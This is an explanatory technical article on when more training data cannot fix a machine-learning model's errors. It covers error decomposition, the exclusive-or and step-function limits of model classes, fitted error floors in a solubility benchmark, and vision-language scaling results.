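# When more data cannot fix a failure because the model class cannot represent the constraint

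## Which errors does more data remove, and which does it leave?

Supervised machine learning builds a program from examples rather than written instructions. The examples, called training data, pair inputs with correct outputs, such as photographs with the names of what they show, or the opening of a sentence with the word that follows. The program is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the program's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the examples. The procedure is broadly the same for a straight line fitted to points on a graph, which has two weights, and a large language model, which has billions.

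The layout of the formula, called its architecture, stays fixed while the weights change. All the functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary make up its model class, also called the hypothesis class. For the straight line, the class contains every straight line and no curve. If the points follow a curve, ten million more of them will only give a better-placed straight line. This is a simple example of a representational barrier, an error that stays above a tolerable level however much data one adds while keeping the model class fixed, because no setting of the weights comes close enough to what the task requires. Noisy labels, missing inputs and faulty training can leave an error that looks just like it.

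### Four parts of one error

Statisticians split the error of a trained model into parts with different causes. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, do this by comparing four predictors. Write $E(f)$ for the average loss of a predictor $f$ on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. The best predictor of all, $f^*$, may be any function of the inputs. The best member of the model class $F$ is $f^*_F$. Given $n$ training examples, $f_n$ is the member of $F$ with the lowest loss on those examples, and $\tilde f_n$ is the member that training returns, since training usually stops short of the exact minimum. The total error is then a sum:

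$$E(\tilde f_n) = \underbrace{E(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Bottou and Bousquet write out the last three terms, averaged over the random draw of the training set. They measure error relative to the irreducible term, which statisticians usually call the Bayes risk, as in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008).

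More data shrinks the estimation error but not the approximation or irreducible errors, which don't depend on the number of rows, $n$. For a class with $d$ weights that enter linearly, the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet give on the estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rows. They call this rate pessimistic in many cases. However, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes that for every learning algorithm, there is some data distribution on which the error approaches the Bayes risk arbitrarily slowly. An estimation error that shrinks this slowly is easy to mistake for an error that more data cannot remove.

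Enlarging the model class lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, because the best member of the larger class is at least as good. In the textbook account, it also raises the estimation error, because with more candidates it is easier to pick a wrong one that happens to fit a finite sample. However, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that very large networks need not generalise badly. Although the classical bounds suggest that some networks in practical use are too large to learn, it notes that the bounds do not prove this. A different class of the same size can also help if its members suit the task better.

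New input variables can reduce the irreducible error. When the loss is the squared difference, the lowest possible error equals the variance that remains in the answer once the inputs are known, a standard result that *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) restates. A variable that adds new information about the answer reduces that variance, so error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) adds that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

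Better labels can reduce two parts of the error. Random mistakes in the training labels mostly average out as rows accumulate, so cleaning the labels does roughly what collecting more rows would do. Random mistakes in the test labels set a minimum measured error that only better labels can lower. Systematic mistakes, where annotators all mislabel the same kind of case, are worse because more data makes the model reproduce them more faithfully, and a test set with the same mistakes doesn't count them as errors.

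Better training (longer runs, fresh starting weights, another optimiser) reduces the optimisation error. More data can increase this error when computing time is fixed, because each pass over a larger dataset takes longer. Bottou and Bousquet built their framework around this tradeoff. When computing time is the main limit, a less precise optimiser can reach a lower total error by processing more examples.

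Researchers disagree about whether to call errors caused by the model class "irreducible". Some do, because more data cannot remove them, while others call them reducible because a better class would. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, traces the disagreement to the choice of definitions. The four-part split avoids this disagreement by giving the model class a separate term.

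Language models offer a large-scale version of the same accounting. The scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) puts the loss of a model with $N$ weights and $D$ words or word-pieces of training text at

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to training runs. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reads the terms as irreducible, approximation and estimation error. Hold $N$ fixed, let $D$ grow without limit, and the loss settles at $E + A/N^{\alpha}$. The 2022 experiments showed how far the balance can be off. With the same computing budget as the earlier model Gopher, the authors trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the weights, on four times the text, and it did better on nearly every task they measured. Gopher's larger class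 had been starved of data.

The constant $E$ is extrapolated, not directly observed. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 0.593 bits per byte of text in one setting, where the best model measured reached 0.638. If the extrapolation holds, better models could remove about 0.045 bits per byte. Majumdar also divides what the prompt leaves undetermined into what extra context could settle, such as a fact the model could look up, and what nothing settles because the right output depends on taste.

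### A task that no straight line solves

The smallest well-known representational barrier has four data points. Exclusive-or takes two true-or-false inputs and returns true when exactly one of them is true. Write true as +1 and false as −1, and the possible inputs become the corners of a square, with the two "true" answers at opposite corners and the two "false" answers at the other two. A linear classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and answers "true" when the result is positive. To get every corner right it would need

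$$w_1 - w_2 + b > 0, \qquad -w_1 + w_2 + b > 0,$$
$$w_1 + w_2 + b < 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives $b > 0$, and adding the two below gives $b < 0$, so no weights satisfy all four. A linear classifier can get three of the four corners right. For example, $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ computes the ordinary "or" and is wrong only when both inputs are true. If the four corners are equally likely, the best linear classifier therefore errs on one case in four, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

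Adding one hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between input and output, removes the error. The lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024), from the University of Notre Dame, give a network with two hidden units. False is now coded as 0 and true as 1. One unit computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$, the other computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, and the output is the first value minus twice the second. The output is 1 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise. Such a network needs only one example of each of the four input combinations, and after twenty random draws the chance that at least one combination is still missing is about 1.3 per cent.

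Now suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, in both training and testing. The network's error settles at 10 per cent, all of it irreducible. The linear classifier's predictions differ from the labels 10 per cent of the time at three corners and 90 per cent of the time at the fourth. Its average error is 30 per cent, of which 10 points are irreducible error and 20 are approximation error. Cleaning the labels would reduce this to 25 per cent, switching to the network would reduce it to 10, and doing both would reduce it to zero.

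A linear classifier can also solve the task if it is given a third column holding the product $x_1x_2$. In the ±1 coding, exclusive-or is $-x_1x_2$, so a single weight of −1 on the new column is enough. The column adds no information to the other two, so the irreducible error stays the same, but it expands the set of functions the linear classifier can represent. When a new feature improves a model, we therefore can't tell from the improvement alone whether the old inputs lacked information or the old model class couldn't use it.

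Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the impossibility result in 1969. According to the companion notes *Perceptrons* (2024), it helped bring on the first "AI winter" of the 1970s, a period of reduced interest in the field. The theorem covered only networks without a hidden layer, but according to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, funding agencies and much of the field concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could express exclusive-or, but they did not know how to train them, which is a different obstacle from being unable to express the function.

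### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Networks of this kind can come close to any continuous function if they have enough hidden units. By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ at every point $x$ in the cube. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a version in 1989 for hidden units whose response rises continuously from 0 to 1, and later proofs extended it to practically any response that is not a polynomial.

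The universal approximation theorem does not show that a given neural network can represent any function, although *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that, since the rise of deep networks, researchers have implicitly assumed that the model class is large enough to contain the truth. The theorem covers only continuous targets, which excludes functions with sudden jumps, and only a bounded region, outside which the network may do anything. It guarantees closeness only to within $\varepsilon$, which may not satisfy a rule that tolerates no violation. Most importantly, it puts no limit on the number of hidden units, whereas an engineer fixes that number before training starts. A network with 500 hidden units cannot represent some functions, even if a network with five million units could approximate them.

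The theorem is also purely about existence. It contains no method for finding the weights.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) formally defines the same boundary. A task is expressible in a class if some member of the class gives the right answer on every input, whether or not that member can be learned from data. This definition rules out tasks only when the class is restricted, because the set of all functions contains a solution to every task. A claim that a task is inexpressible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the architecture, its size and the form of its inputs.

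### Three strengths of "cannot"

Claims that a kind of network cannot do a task come in three strengths:

1. No member of the class does it, at any size.
2. Some member does it, but the size needed grows with the problem, so that any given network fails once the problem is large enough.
3. A member of the network's own class does it, and training does not reach that member.

Claims 1 and 2 describe representational barriers. Claim 3 describes optimisation error, whose remedy is better training in the same class.

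Ordinary networks rarely fail at a task regardless of size, because of the universal approximation theorem, but Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built a network that does. Their tasks are sums modulo 97, such as computing $2a+3b$ from $a$ and $b$ and returning the remainder after division by 97. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and raises it to a fixed power $k$. Expanding $(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^k$ always gives the same $k+1$ terms, $x_1^k$, $x_1^{k-1}x_2$, and so on to $x_2^k$. Extra hidden units change the coefficients of those terms but never add a new one. Since the inputs are encoded as points on a circle, the task $ma+nb$ corresponds to the single term $x_1^m x_2^n$, and for the tasks they tried, the network can represent it only if $m+n=k$.

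They trained this network 585 times, on 39 tasks with five values of $k$ and three random starts each. Algebra predicted failure in 510 runs, and all 510 failed, with accuracy no better than guessing even on the training examples. It predicted success in the other 75, and 74 succeeded. The exception was an optimisation error, which went away with longer training and a cap on the size of each step. An ordinary network fitted the training data on all 39 tasks, so the tasks themselves did not cause the failures. They chose the architecture because its limits are easy to calculate, and it resembles nothing in practical use. Its limits also depend on how the inputs are encoded. When Kam and colleagues let training adjust the encoding of $a$ and $b$ as well, the network solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every $k$, failing only on the product $ab$.

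The size a network needs can grow with the problem. Suppose a network must follow a zigzag line with 100 turns. A hidden unit of the form $\max(0, wx+b)$ adds at most one bend to the output, so a network with one input and 50 such units in one hidden layer draws a line with at most 51 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the zigzag's middle height only once, but following the zigzag takes 101 crossings. The network must therefore miss by at least half the zigzag's height somewhere, no matter what data it is trained on. A hundred units are enough for this zigzag, but one with 200 turns needs more.

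That argument gives a lower bound, a size below which every network fails. Most published constructions give upper bounds, sizes that are sufficient, which are weak evidence that smaller networks would fail. *Feedforward Neural Networks* builds an approximation by laying a grid over the inputs. For a function whose Lipschitz constant (the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes) is 10, and a tolerance of 0.01, the grid has 2,000 cells with one input and about eight million with two. Another construction might need far fewer. Parity, the generalisation of exclusive-or to $n$ inputs, returns true when an odd number of them are true. The general recipe in the same notes, which lists every input that should give "true", needs 524,288 entries for parity on 20 inputs, but networks whose size grows in proportion to $n$ can compute parity exactly.

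Parity is also the standard example of a solution that training fails to find. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, cannot learn the class of such networks in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $n$. This is a worst-case result, so some target in the class is hard for gradient descent, but most may be easy. It also covers only the version that uses the whole dataset at every step, while practitioners mostly use random batches. Still, it shows that a network's ability to express a function does not guarantee that training can find it efficiently. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) similarly warns that the functions a network can learn from its starting weights are typically fewer than those it can express.

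Kam and colleagues may have mistaken a training failure for a limit on what a network can represent. In a side experiment, they trained an ordinary network with a bottleneck of $d$ units to add on the 97-hour clock. With $d$ at 1 or 2 it could not fit its training data, with 4 or 8 it memorised the data without generalising, and from 16 upwards it generalised. They attribute the failure at 1 and 2 to a lack of expressive power. But one bottleneck unit can carry the plain sum $s=a+b$. Three $\max(0,\cdot)$ hidden units can then subtract 97 whenever $s$ is at least 97, leaving a remainder $r$, and an output score of $2cr-c^2$ for each candidate answer $c$ is highest at $c=r$. A solution therefore exists at $d=1$, provided the units have the usual constant terms, so the failure there was in training. This does not affect their main result, on the network with fixed powers, because that result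 rests on algebra.

### When the examples come from somewhere else

The four-part split assumes that the model meets the same mix of cases in use as in training. A difference between the two mixes is called distribution shift. Suppose the training data for exclusive-or never include the corner where both inputs are true. Exclusive-or and "or" agree on the other three corners, so a network cannot learn from any amount of this data which one its users want. If it learns "or" and then meets all four corners equally often, it errs on one case in four, the same error rate as the best linear classifier. A single example from the missing corner would correct the network but not the linear classifier, which can fit the other three corners perfectly but cannot fit all four.

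*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a related case, which shows that the source of the data can matter more than the amount. Unlimited data from the setting where the model is used fail to remove an uncertainty that one sample from elsewhere would remove. The paper disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, as the kind that more data removes.

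Exclusive-or can produce the same 25 per cent error in at least six ways.

| Set-up | Source of the error | Does more data from the same source help? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, clean data from all four corners | Approximation | No | A hidden layer, or a product column |
| Network, one label in four flipped at random | Irreducible | No | Better labels |
| Network, second input blank in half the cases | Irreducible | No | Recording the input |
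| Network, training stuck with three corners right | Optimisation | No | Better training |
| Network, one corner absent from the source | Distribution shift | No | One example from that corner |
| Network, one corner absent from a small sample by chance | Estimation | Yes | More rows |

In the last two set-ups, the model makes no mistakes on its training data. In the other four, given a large sample, it gets about a quarter of that data wrong as well.

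## What does it show when an error curve flattens?

To find out whether more data would help, researchers often train the same model on 5 per cent of their data, then 10, then 20 and so on, and plot the test error against the number of training examples. The curve usually drops quickly and then levels off. To estimate where it is heading, they fit a saturating power law:

$$\text{error}(N) = aN^{-b} + c$$

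$N$ is the number of training examples, $a$ sets how much error data can remove, $b$ sets how fast that error shrinks as $N$ grows, and $c$ is the error floor. With $a=10$, $b=0.5$ and $c=0.3$, the error is 1.3 after a hundred examples, 0.4 after ten thousand and 0.31 after a million.

Researchers then compare $c$ with the noise in the labels, which they usually estimate from repeated measurements of the same thing. If $c$ is clearly higher, they attribute the gap to the model, since neither noise nor a shortage of data seems to explain it. But $c$ includes all the error that extra rows don't remove: approximation error, and also error from missing inputs, training that fails at every dataset size, and test cases unlike the training cases. $c$ is also extrapolated, so it may be wrong.

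### Two floors with known causes

Patel and Soltanalian (2026), in *The Structure Gap*, work out a case where the model class contains the right answer. A device, such as a scanner, turns a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $x$, into $m$ readings, $y = Ax + \xi$. The matrix $A$ describes the device, and $\xi$ is random noise. The hidden numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the task is to recover them from the readings. Someone who knows $A$ and the noise level can calculate the best estimator, which multiplies $y$ by a fixed matrix $W_\star$. A learner who does not know $A$ must fit a matrix to $N$ example pairs of $x$ and $y$ by least squares. When $N$ is greater than $m+1$, its average error is

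$$\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_e)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\frac{m\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_e)}{N-m-1}}_{\text{estimation}}$$

$\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of $x - W_\star y$, the errors that even the best estimator makes. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_e)$, is the sum of the variances of those $d$ errors, which is the best estimator's total squared error. For each hidden number, the learner must estimate one weight for each of the $m$ readings. With 32 readings, as in Patel and Soltanalian's experiment, the estimation error is 48 per cent of this irreducible error at $N=100$, 3.3 per cent at 1,000 and 0.3 per cent at 10,000. The curve flattens well above zero, although the approximation error is exactly zero.

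The floor here exists because the readings do not contain enough information to determine $x$. Measuring the labels twice would hide this cause. The labels are the true values of $x$, so the estimated noise would be zero and the whole floor would look like a fault in the model.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, analyses the opposite case, where part of the target lies outside the class. Wang writes the target as a sum of orthogonal components, which means that the squared errors from leaving out different components simply add up. Leaving out component $k$ costs $c_k^2$. An architecture can represent only the components in a set $S$, called its support, so its error at any stage is

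$$\underbrace{\sum_{k \notin S} c_k^2}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \in S,\ \text{not yet learned}} c_k^2}_{\text{shrinks with resources}}$$

For example, on the four corners of the exclusive-or problem, coded as ±1, the functions $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are orthogonal, and a linear model can combine only the first three. If the target is $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_1x_2$, the squared error of the linear model settles at $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and all of it is approximation error.

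The order in which a system learns its supported components doesn't affect this floor, but it does affect the error before the system reaches it. In one of Wang's examples, two systems have each learned three of the same six components. One has an error of 0.41 and the other 0.35, because the components the second has learned are more valuable. Wang warns that over a short range of sizes, slow learning of supported components can look the same as a missing component.

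Patel and Soltanalian also prove a bound that shows how long such a false floor can last. Suppose inputs fall into $M$ equally likely groups, each with its own true-or-false label, and the label of one group reveals nothing about the others. A learner can only guess the labels of groups it has not seen, so in the worst case its expected error is at least $\frac12(1-1/M)^N$ after $N$ examples. With a million groups, the bound is 0.4995 after 1,000 examples, 0.495 after 10,000 and 0.45 after 100,000. A lookup table that remembers every label it has seen would bring the error down to 0.003 after five million examples, but anyone who saw only the first three points would probably report a floor not far below chance.

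The floor also depends on the test set. In another experiment, Patel and Soltanalian trained neural networks to decide whether a path connects two points in an eight-point graph. An ordinary network given 16,384 training examples was right 97.8 per cent of the time on new eight-point graphs, but only 73.1 per cent on 24-point graphs. A graph neural network, which passes information along the connections, scored 99.97 and 95.5 per cent. More eight-point examples could improve the ordinary network's score on eight-point graphs by at most 2.2 percentage points, and might not improve its score on larger graphs at all.

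### The solubility benchmark

Chemists want to predict how much of a substance, the solute, will dissolve in a given liquid, the solvent. Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this task in *SC³* from 101,535 published measurements, covering 1,327 solutes and 206 solvents. They measure solubility on a logarithmic scale, where an error of one unit means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

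To estimate the noise, they took 481 combinations of solute and solvent that more than one independent source had measured. They fitted a smooth curve of solubility against temperature to each source's data, then averaged the absolute gaps between the curves, which gave 0.106 log units, or a factor of about 1.3. They had first merged sources that appeared to have copied each other, because counting them separately would have made the noise look too small. They had also left out unreliable sources, which would have made it look larger. With those included, the average is 0.158. The best of the 31 models they tested had an error of 0.561 on their broadest set of unseen solutes, about five times the noise.

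They then asked whether more data would close the gap. They trained four models on seven fractions of the 61,403 training rows, from 5 to 100 per cent, and fitted the saturating power law to each set of results. One model was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The other three were versions of a neural network called FastProp with about 310,000, 3 million and 9 million weights. The fitted floors were:

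| Model | New solute–solvent combinations | New solvents | New solutes ("gold" set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.480 | 0.601 | 0.292 |
| FastProp, 310,000 weights | 0.438 | 0.659 | 0.787 |
| FastProp, 3 million | 0.475 | 0.648 | 0.806 |
| FastProp, 9 million | 0.468 | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| *Estimated noise* | *0.147* | *0.034* | *0.008* |

Ramani and colleagues compared each error floor with the noise in its own test set, not with the overall noise figure of 0.106. They report gaps of 0.28 to 0.77, although the largest in their results is 0.80. Because every floor was above the noise, they concluded that the problem was representation, not the volume of data.

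The smallest and largest gaps both come from the gold set, where the curves hardly fell. LightGBM's fitted exponent there is 0.01. At that rate, halving the error that data can remove would take $2^{100}$ times as many rows. Even with the full training set, the fitted curve is about 0.4 above its supposed floor, so we can learn very little about LightGBM from 0.292. The fits on the other two test sets are much better, and the gaps there run from 0.29 to 0.66.

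The noise estimate matters just as much. Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, trained FastProp and another network on an earlier version of the same database and reached the opposite conclusion. They put the noise at 0.5 to 1 log units, judged that their models were approaching it, and called for more accurate measurements. If the noise is that high, the fitted floors of 0.44 to 0.48 for new combinations leave no gap to explain. Ramani and colleagues' lower estimate is better supported for this benchmark because they measured disagreement directly in the data they used. A real gap therefore remains, but its cause is less clear than they suggest.

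### More rows, but hardly any more molecules

The 61,403 training rows cover only 1,144 solutes, in 6,840 combinations with 25 solvents. Most rows repeat one of these combinations at another temperature. The whole field's data follows this pattern. *BigSolDB 2.0, dataset of solubility values for organic compounds in different solvents* describes 103,944 values for just 1,448 compounds.

According to the appendix of *SC³*, the seven fractions were "stratified by solvent", so each kept the same mix of solvents. The appendix describes no sampling by molecule, so the fractions were presumably random draws of rows. The average solute has 54 rows. If every solute had that many, a random 5 per cent of the rows would include about 94 per cent of the solutes. By the same reasoning, 40 per cent of the rows would include about 99 per cent of the combinations of solute and solvent. The true percentages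 are probably lower because the real data are less even. Still, increasing the number of rows twentyfold added few new molecules, and past the middle of the curve it added little except more temperatures.

Training on aspirin at nine temperatures instead of four may do little to help a model predict the solubility of a different drug. That could explain the flat curves on the gold set, which contains only solutes missing from the training data. In the test set of new combinations, 520 of the 534 solutes also appear in training, so the shortage there would be of solute-solvent pairs. The training data covers fewer than a quarter of the 28,600 possible pairs of its 1,144 solutes and 25 solvents.

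The training errors also suggest a shortage of data. The curve fitted to the smallest FastProp network gives a training error of about 0.23 on the full training set, roughly the noise level in those rows. The network's error on new combinations was twice that. With enough fresh examples from the same source as the test set, its training and test errors would eventually meet. If the network could not represent the underlying pattern, training error would rise to meet test error. Ramani and colleagues observed that the gap between the two stops changing, and took this as evidence against overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. But we would also expect the gap to stay open if new rows kept repeating the same molecules.

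In a further experiment, the smallest network first trained on about a million calculated solvation energies, which measure how strongly a solvent attracts a dissolved molecule. These covered 11,029 solutes, nearly ten times as many as the benchmark's training set. After further training on the benchmark, the network's error on the gold set was 0.755, compared with 0.805 without the extra data. The fitted floor for this architecture had been 0.787, so the extra data brought the error below it. The margin is about as large as the variation between random starts, but if the floor were a true limit, the error should have stayed above it. With the extra data, the network reached 0.784 using only 5 per cent of the benchmark's rows.

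Ramani and colleagues also tried the same network on a version of the task at a single temperature, 298 K, where its error on the gold set was 0.468 without any extra data. They split the data for this version by combination, not by molecule, so the training set may have included gold-set solutes in other solvents. If it did, that would help explain the large improvement, but the test cases also changed, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

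Missing information is another possible cause. The models received each molecule as 158 calculated properties, called descriptors. Some molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and the two forms of tryptophan, an amino acid, differed by a median of 0.43 log units in the same solvent at the same temperature. Descriptors that ignore handedness give both forms identical inputs, so no model can do better than predict the midpoint, which is off by about 0.2 for each. The error is irreducible with those inputs, though chemists might reasonably call it a representation problem. The benchmark contains few such pairs, so they can account for only a small part of the gap.

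Some evidence suggests that the description of the molecules matters more generally. When Ramani and colleagues replaced the descriptors with "fingerprints", which record the molecular fragments present, the error of one tree model rose from 0.593 to 0.766. This still does not show whether the fingerprints lacked information or the trees could not use it. The gap seems unlikely to be due to the network being too small, because the version with 9 million weights did no better on new combinations than the one with 310,000.

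The benchmark does show that collecting more rows of the same kind would probably not help much. To find out whether more molecules would help, Ramani and colleagues could repeat the experiment with 100, 200, 400 and then all 1,144 solutes, keeping every row for each solute included.

### The same measurements can fit very different floors

Even with the right kind of data, a fitted floor can be badly wrong. Consider two invented curves, measured at seven sizes in the same proportions as the solubility fractions:

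$$\text{A: } 4.92N^{-0.4} + 0.40 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1.217N^{-0.09}$$

| Training examples | Curve A (floor 0.40) | Curve B (floor 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.600 | 0.592 |
| 6,000 | 0.552 | 0.556 |
| 12,000 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| 24,000 | 0.487 | 0.491 |
| 36,000 | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| 48,000 | 0.466 | 0.461 |
| 60,000 | 0.460 | 0.452 |
| *600,000* | *0.424* | *0.367* |
| *6,000,000* | *0.410* | *0.299* |

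Curves A and B differ by at most 0.01 at the seven measured sizes. FastProp's errors on new combinations varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.025, so noise could easily hide the difference. If curve A is right, two-thirds of the error at 3,000 examples is permanent, whereas none of it is if curve B is right. The two would be easy to tell apart with ten times the data.

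This happens because changes in one of the three constants can be offset by changes in the others. A curve with a lower floor and a slower decline looks much like one with a higher floor and a faster decline. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes this coupling and notes that extrapolation magnifies the uncertainty. Errors in the floor also distort the estimated rate of decline. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the constant term, which represents the floor, changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two on six language models from the Pythia series.

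More runs do not necessarily improve an estimate of the error floor if they cover the same narrow range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared several scaling laws, each fitted to a separate sample of 128 training runs on models with 4 to 34 million weights. The laws made similar predictions near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. The paper advises against trusting such estimates until the curve has begun to level off.

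The solubility curves for new combinations and new solvents pass that test. They bend more sharply than curve A, and a formula with no floor, like curve B, would fit them poorly. But a curve can level off and later fall again, or keep falling slowly because of a second process that the first one hides. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted two formulas to the same language-model losses, plotted against computing power. An ordinary saturating power law gave a floor of 1.042, but adding a second power-law term fitted the losses better and lowered the estimated floor to 0.106.

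*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends fitting the curve to the smaller runs and checking whether it predicts a larger one. The book adds that a fitted power law does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it, so even a correct prediction would not show why the error flattens.

### Questions that stay wrong as models grow

Another way to look for permanent errors is to follow individual test questions. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* with 26 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The language part of each model had between 1 and 72 billion weights. The researchers also varied the image size, which changed the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image). They did not vary the training data, so their results cover the effects of larger models and more detailed images but not of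 more training examples.

One study tracked each question through every size and setting within a series of related models, giving 19,890 histories. In 30.7 per cent of these, average accuracy was below 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options. In these low-accuracy histories, the probability the models gave to the right answer rose by an average of only 0.014 from the quarter of settings that used the least computing power to the quarter that used the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of middling difficulty.

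The average change was small, but individual histories moved in both directions. Among the persistently wrong histories that Zhao and colleagues examined more closely, the probability of the right answer rose by more than 0.05 in 32 per cent and fell by more than 0.05 in 28 per cent. When they counted only histories with low scores at the highest settings and almost no response to scale, the share was 8 to 10 per cent. This is a better estimate of how many questions scaling does not affect over this range than the larger figure of 30.7 per cent, which mostly measures how many questions are hard.

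Zhao and colleagues also fitted floors to the average error on each benchmark, but these are much less reliable. On HR-Bench, a test of fine detail in large images, the fitted floor for all five series was 0.001, the lowest value the procedure allowed. That would mean scaling could eventually remove nearly all errors, yet 23 per cent of the HR-Bench histories they examined closely were in the persistently wrong group. On TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, resampling the images gave a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.54 for one series' floor. A fitted floor can therefore be near zero even when models keep getting some questions wrong, or suggest a limit that the data do not establish.

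The persistent errors were more common in reasoning questions (42 per cent) than in perception questions (27 per cent), and the highest fitted floor, 0.78, was for reasoning about aerial and satellite images. This could reflect a limit of the architecture, but it could equally reflect too few aerial images in training, details too small to see after resizing, or mistakes in the answer key. A researcher could test whether the cause is too few aerial images by training one of the same models on more of them and asking the same questions again.

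## What happens when a continuous network has to learn a jump?

For some tasks, a short mathematical proof can show that the model class is at fault, which a flattening error curve rarely does. This is clearest when the correct output jumps, so that a tiny change in the input requires a large change in the output. Almost all neural networks compute continuous functions because they are composed of continuous operations. Their output can change very steeply, but it has to pass through all the values in between, and the universal approximation theorem doesn't cover targets that jump.

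### The unit step

The simplest jump is the unit step, which is 0 when $x$ is negative and 1 otherwise. Suppose a continuous function $f$ has the value $v$ at zero. Just left of zero, $f(x)$ is still close to $v$ but the right answer is 0, so the error is close to $|v|$. At zero itself the right answer is 1, so the error is $|1-v|$. Since $|v|$ and $|1-v|$ add up to at least 1, at least one of them is ½ or more. Any interval around zero, however small, therefore contains inputs where $f$ is wrong by at least ½, or by an amount as close to ½ as we like. This is true of every continuous network, regardless of how much data it is trained on or how many hidden units it has.

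The average error behaves quite differently. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, and compare its values at $-x$ and $x$. The target rises by 1 between these points while $f$ rises by at most $2Kx$, so the errors at the two points add up to at least $1-2Kx$. Summing over all such pairs, out to $x = 1/(2K)$ where the bound reaches zero, gives the smallest possible total absolute error:

$$\int_0^{1/(2K)} (1-2Kx)\,dx = \frac{1}{4K}$$

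A straight ramp that climbs from 0 at $x=-1/(2K)$ to 1 at $x=1/(2K)$ achieves this. The area between the ramp and the step consists of two triangles, each $1/(2K)$ wide and ½ high. Two hidden units can compute the ramp as $\max(0, Kx+\tfrac12) - \max(0, Kx-\tfrac12)$, so a steeper ramp needs larger weights but not a larger network.

| $K$ | Worst error | Total absolute error | Inputs between −1 and 1 with an error above 0.1 |
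|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.04% |

With $K=100$, a test on 100 random inputs has a two-in-three chance of showing no error above 0.1. The task would then look solved, even though the worst error is the same as at $K=1$.

More data also reduces the average error. If $N$ examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the jump lies in a gap about $2/N$ wide, and a straight line across the gap has a total error of at most about $1/N$. The unit step is therefore a representational barrier when every output must be nearly right, but not when only the average error matters, unless the class limits the slope $K$, for example by capping the weights. The total error then cannot fall below $1/(4K)$.

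A program can compute the step exactly by rounding the ramp, reporting 1 whenever it is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. Classifiers work this way: a continuous network produces scores, and a final rule picks the highest. Rounding doesn't help when the output is a quantity such as an angle, where every value is a possible answer.

### Why one angle is not enough

Suppose a continuous network receives a picture of a dial and outputs the pointer's angle as a single number. Let $f(t)$ be its output when the pointer has turned $t$ degrees, with $t$ running from 0 to 360. The pictures at 0 and 360 degrees are identical, so $f(0)=f(360)$, and the difference $t-f(t)$ grows by 360 over the full turn. Because this difference changes continuously, it must at some point equal 180 degrees, give or take a whole number of turns, and there the network's output is the direction opposite to the pointer's.

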